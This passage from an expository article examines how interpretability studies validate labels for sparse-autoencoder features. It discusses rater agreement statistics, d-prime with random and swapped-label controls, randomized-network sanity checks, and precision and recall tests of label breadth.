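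Real raters have some skill, and suggestions are often right. Suppose that half the labels are correct, and that a rater working alone judges 65 percent of them correctly. When shown a suggestion, she copies it 70 percent of the time and otherwise uses her own judgment. If the mistakes in two such raters' own judgments are independent, the results are as follows.

| Suggestions | Each rater's accuracy | Raw agreement | Kappa |
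|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 54.5% | 0.09 |
| Right 80% of the time | 75.5% | 78.7% | 0.57 |
| Right 50% of the time | 54.5% | 74.9% | 0.50 |

Good suggestions raise accuracy by about 10 points and worthless ones lower it by about 10. Kappa rises sharply in both cases, so a researcher could not tell from kappa alone which suggestions had helped.

In the pure copying model, each rater's kappa with the suggestions is d, which is higher than the d² between the two raters. Choi and colleagues' kappa of 0.715 is between an expert and the model. They could not measure kappa between two experts who had both seen the suggestions, because only one expert saw them for each transcript. Two experts who each had a kappa of 0.715 with balanced yes-or-no suggestions would have a kappa of 0.51 with each other, even if they guessed whenever they didn't copy a suggestion. The real task allowed several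 topics per paragraph, so this is only a rough guide.

### Two researchers and 40 interpretations

*From Input to Output*, published in September 2026, reports some of the highest agreement figures for SAE features. Its system writes a three-part interpretation: what activates the feature, which words the feature promotes, and how the two connect. In the paper's example, a feature responds to words about cats and promotes affectionate words such as "cute". The two researchers had a weighted kappa of 0.841 when rating how plausible that connection was and a kappa of 0.576 when classifying it.

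Although the researchers worked blind and could not copy each other's ratings or the system's, they both judged the same interpretation, which the system had written. The 0.841 therefore shows that two experienced people can apply a plausibility scale consistently to a finished interpretation, but it does not show that either would have reached that interpretation alone.

The raters' raw agreement and kappa on pass-or-fail decisions imply that each passed either roughly 70 percent or roughly 30 percent of the interpretations, so they were not approving everything.

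The researchers may still have relied on a shared cue other than the evidence. Anyone who knows how people talk about cats would find a connection between cats and "cute" plausible and one between cats and tax law implausible, so two people could agree without knowing what the feature does. Including interpretations taken from other features would have helped show how much the researchers relied on the evidence, but the study reports no such control.

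The relationship labels are less reliable, partly because the two researchers used them at different rates. They agreed on 28 of 40 features, and the published kappa of 0.576 then implies expected agreement of about 29 percent. If they had used the three labels at the same rates, expected agreement would have been at least 33 percent. One researcher may have required a closer connection before calling two ideas related, even though both had read the same interpretation.

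This affects one of the paper's main findings, that 70.7 percent of features with reliable descriptions of both their inputs and their effects have different meanings at the two ends. A language model assigned the labels behind that percentage, and the human check compares the two researchers' labels with each other, not with the model's.

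## How can a study tell a shared reading from a correct one?

The two researchers in *From Input to Output* could agree that an interpretation was plausible without either knowing whether it was true. Raters in other studies can also share a mistake, and adding more raters of the same kind will not expose it.

A study can catch such mistakes only if it includes something that could prove the raters wrong. It can mix in examples with no feature behind them, compare the network with one that has learned nothing, test the label on new inputs, or offer labels that belong to other features. These checks rule out different explanations for a favourable rating, but the invented latent's false label, "measurements in medical notes", would pass most of them.

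### Control sets mixed in blind

The simplest check is to mix random sets in with the real ones without telling the raters. The hit rate is the share of real sets in which raters report a pattern, and the false-alarm rate is the share of random sets in which they do. A rater who sees patterns everywhere will also have a high hit rate, so researchers have to consider both rates together.

Signal detection theory, which studies how people distinguish signals from noise, combines them in a statistic called d-prime:

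d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The theory assumes that every set gives the rater a stronger or weaker impression of a pattern, and that she says yes when the impression passes her threshold. If the impressions from real and random sets follow two bell curves of equal width, d-prime is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. D-prime is 0 when she cannot tell real from random sets, however often she says yes.

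The last column below shows d-prime, calculated here from the counts of annotators' answers in the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues.

| Sets | Yes answers | Share | d-prime, against random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 42 of 50 | 84% | 1.4 |
| Random directions | 60 of 66 | 91% | 1.8 |
| Random sets | 19 of 58 | 33% | – |

The annotators could clearly tell top-activating sentences from random ones, but real neurons did no better than random directions. The 95 percent intervals are roughly 0.9 to 2.0 for neurons and 1.2 to 2.3 for random directions, and they should be wider, because two people judged each set and their answers were not independent. The higher figure for random directions could therefore be due to chance. It is not due to an uneven mix of texts, since weighting the four collections equally still gives about 1.5 for neurons and 1.8 for random directions.

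The result depends heavily on the choice of control. If the random directions are the noise, the neurons' d-prime is z(0.84) − z(0.91), or about −0.3. A study with only random sets as controls would have reported that its raters could recognize neurons, when they had recognized only that somebody had sorted the sentences.

D-prime measures raters' skill separately from their strictness, so it also helps in comparing studies. Raters with the same d-prime of 1.4 but a false-alarm rate of 10 percent would have found a pattern in about 56 percent of the neurons. One paper could therefore report that 84 percent of its features are interpretable and another 56 percent, even though the features were equally clear and the raters equally able.

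A high d-prime against random sets shows that the examples have something in common and that raters can see it. The invented latent would pass this test easily, because its six snippets are all medical. Random directions are a harder control, but even if the features clearly scored higher than random directions, that result would be an average over many features, and some of their labels could still be wrong.

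### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can also randomize part of the network or the SAE, then repeat the whole procedure. If the scores hardly change, they cannot be measuring what the randomized part had learned.

An SAE has an encoder, which calculates how strongly each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the directions that rebuild the activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set one of these parts to random values and trained the rest on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In one version they froze the decoder. In a looser version, each decoder direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. In the last version they froze the encoder.

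This study used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge. It wrote a label for each of 200 latents from up to 15 top-activating passages, and a separate copy used the label to predict which of 100 passages activated the latent. Half of the passages did, so guessing would score 0.50. The loosely constrained SAE averaged about 0.87 and the fully trained one 0.90. The researchers also read the passages for some of the best-scoring latents and found clear themes such as kindness and future deadlines, but they did not run a blind test with human raters.

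These scores are easy to overinterpret. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another, learned direction, while two unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The looser version therefore had considerable room to learn. The encoder matters more for ratings, because it determines which passages activate a latent, and raters, human or machine, see only those passages. Both decoder versions had a trained encoder, so the frozen encoder is the closest test of what raters look at. It did much worse, with only about 30 percent of its latents scoring above 0.7.

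Shi and colleagues similarly argue that none of these versions removes everything the SAE learned. They also cite an experiment in which researchers edited a few latents to try to control how GPT-2 completes sentences about two people. An SAE with a frozen decoder did markedly worse at this than a trained one. High interpretability scores are thus weak evidence about an SAE's directions, but some other tests do detect what they have learned.

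*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the language model intact, whereas *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* randomizes it and trains an ordinary SAE on the result. The second study used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. Here too, a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, both wrote the labels and judged them. It was given passages with some tokens marked and judged whether the marked tokens fitted the label, a task known as fuzzing.

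In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomized networks overlapped across the layers. The scores were further apart in the smallest model. They fell to about chance only in a separate control. In that control, the researchers kept the trained model but gave it a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, so even repeats of the same word had different vectors.

That last result suggests why random networks score well. A random network still processes the word "kg" in much the same way each time it appears, and an SAE can pick this up. The resulting latent does respond to "kg", so its label is correct, but the label describes the input text rather than anything the network has learned. Consistent with this, latents from the randomized networks tended to respond to one token or a few. Latents in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens,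 but the interpretability score did not reflect this difference.

The similarity does not extend to every network. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on models trained to continue chess games, where latents can be checked against the actual position on the board. On a 0-to-1 scale of how well single latents identified properties of the position, SAEs scored 0.48 on the trained model and 0.11 on a random one.

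Nobody seems to have given human raters a blind mixture of latents from trained and random language models. The results for BERT's random directions suggest that people would find patterns in both, but those directions came from a trained network. If raters preferred the trained network's latents, that would show training had made them clearer on average. The label on any particular latent could still be too narrow, as the medical label is.

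### Beyond the strongest examples

To test a single label, a study needs inputs that could show it is wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* illustrates what goes wrong without them, using an imaginary neuron that responds to pets. In the test images, two dogs and a cat activate the neuron, while a bear, a monkey and a flamingo do not. Recall is again the share of activating images that fit the label. Precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the neuron. Intersection over union is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of the two.

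| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A rater who sees only the images that activate a feature can measure a label's recall. If the feature responds to pets, the label "animal" has the same recall as "pet". To find out that "animal" is too broad, she would also have to see an image of another animal, such as a bear, that doesn't activate the feature.

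Ratings of top-activating examples are weaker still, because they measure recall only for the strongest activations. Raters would need examples that activate the invented latent less strongly, such as the recipes, to discover that its medical label is too narrow, and examples that don't activate it, such as "3 dogs", to discover that "words that follow a number" is too broad.

The same paper turns this idea into two tests for any measure of a label's quality. The researchers started with a label known to be good. In one test, they randomly deleted half of its positive cases to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the other, they added as many false positive cases as there were true ones to imitate a label that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both tests. They tested 18 measures on neurons from image and language models, using existing labels for the data instead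 of new human ratings.

Recall fell for 99 percent of neurons when the label became too narrow but for none when it became too broad. Precision fell for nearly all neurons when the label became too broad but for only 46 percent when it became too narrow. Five measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve.

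Many of the others failed because most features are rarely active. If a latent is active on 10 out of 10,000 snippets and a label fits those 10 and 10 others, half of the label's positive predictions are wrong, but its accuracy over all the snippets is 99.9 percent. Correlation also failed when the researchers calculated it on a sample of half top-activating inputs and half random ones, a common shortcut in studies of language models. On that sample, correlation fell for only 60 percent of neurons when the label became too broad.

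People can supply the judgments for a sound measure, but having them judge a whole dataset is expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that having three crowdworkers check every image for one neuron and one label would cost about $600, so they chose their images carefully.

A label that passes a test describes the feature correctly on the data used, as far as the people or programs checking the data can tell. If the dataset contains only English, the labels "living room" and "the idea of a living room" will get the same score. If every checker mistakes newts for lizards, the score will include that error.

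### New text that ought to work

Tian and colleagues tested whether features respond to new text that resembles the text known to activate them. They gave a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, 15 snippets that activated a feature and asked it for ten new ones with the same properties. They did not give it a label for the feature, because a poor label could have produced poor snippets. Then they ran the new snippets through the network and recorded the share that activated the feature, which they called the feature's sensitivity.

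Most features did well. But among the 1,347 with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 responded to no more than half of the new snippets and 23 to no more than a fifth. Chance can hardly explain the 23, but it may explain some of the 82, since a feature that responds to 70 percent of such text would respond to five or fewer of ten snippets about 15 percent of the time.

The new snippets might have been poor imitations, so the researchers had people check. Raters compared each text with several of a feature's activating examples, without knowing where the text came from. They recognized the texts written for other features. Of the 62 new snippets that had failed to activate their features, they called 79 percent indistinguishable from the examples and only one unrelated. They called 83 percent of the 24 snippets that did activate the feature indistinguishable. With so few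 activating snippets, the true gap could be 20 points or so, but most of the failed snippets clearly looked right.

In this experiment, raters saw two texts as the same sort of thing, but the feature responded to only one of them. If the raters had labelled these features, their labels would probably have agreed with one another but been too broad.

The fault may lie in the SAE rather than in the reading. Tian and colleagues describe a known problem called feature absorption, in which a latent for mathematics stays inactive on algebra because a more specific algebra latent activates instead. "Mathematics" is then a fair label for the latent, but anyone who used the latent to find all the mathematics in a text would miss the algebra. Average sensitivity was lower in SAEs with more latents, so adding latents may make such gaps more common.

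A label can be too narrow even when sensitivity is high. A language model that saw the invented latent's six snippets would write ten more medical ones, and all ten would activate it. The latent would get a perfect score, even though the test never included a recipe. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* warns that tests that generate inputs from a label have the same weakness and favour labels that are too specific.

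### Swapped labels

When raters see a proposed label, they may accept it because of anchoring or because it is vague. A swapped-label control measures how often this happens. The researcher shows some features with their own labels and others with labels from other features in the dictionary, without telling raters which are which. Ideally each feature appears both ways, with different raters. Another group could see no label, which would show what people find unaided.

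D-prime works here too, with accepted true labels as hits and accepted swapped labels as false alarms. Suppose one group of raters accepts 95 percent of the true labels and 80 percent of the swapped ones, while another accepts 80 and 20 percent. The first group's d-prime is 0.8 and the second's is 1.7. Without swapped labels, the first group would have looked better because it accepted more of the true labels.

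A low d-prime can come from careless raters or from bad labels, since a good rater will reject a feature's own label if it is wrong. It can also come from duplication, because large SAEs often contain several latents with nearly the same meaning. A label borrowed from another latent may therefore fit, and researchers should check for this before they count its acceptance as an error.

So far the evidence on swapped labels for features comes from automated judges. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) had a commercial model, Jev, use labels to predict where 49 GPT-2 features would be active in ordinary web text. The correlation between its predictions and the true activations was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled labels. A small open model scored 0.194 and 0.019. Both models were therefore using the labels, though neither predicted the activations very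 well. *CoSy* (2024) reports a similar contrast for 50 output neurons of image classifiers, whose meanings are known because each stands for a class. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) also shuffles labels across features as a baseline.

Chen found another problem that swapping labels does not solve. On Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their scores, most of the stored activating examples for GPT-2 are 17 tokens long, with the strongest activation in the middle. A rule that uses neither the label nor the text, and answers yes whenever the middle token is marked, got a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on active and inactive examples) of 0.979 on 500 features. The language models that had done the task scored 0.838. The website does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. Under a less favourable assumption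 about where the marks fell, the rule still scored 0.880.

The models showed little sign of having exploited the position of the mark. But a score of 0.838 is much less impressive if someone who ignores the label can beat it. Human raters could pick up the same cue if a study highlights the middle word in real examples and other words in the controls, especially if the raters are told the right answer after each trial. Chen recommends publishing the score of the best label-free rule beside any result, and this applies equally to tests with people.

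In another version of the control, the judge chooses among labels. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), a model that reads both images and text ranks a feature's true description against four others using the same images. Guessing would put the true one first a fifth of the time. The judge's strictness no longer matters because it cannot accept every description, but the true description can still rank first when it fits poorly if the other four fit worse.

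The choice of wrong labels determines how much any of these tests can show. Clinicians like the five who predicted activations for Bouchacourt and Brison would easily reject "football scores" as a label for the invented latent, so "measurements in medical notes" would pass. A harder test would compare it with a similar label, such as "units of measurement after a number". Raters could only guess between the two, so the researcher would know that the page fits both labels and that a prediction task is needed to tell which is correct.
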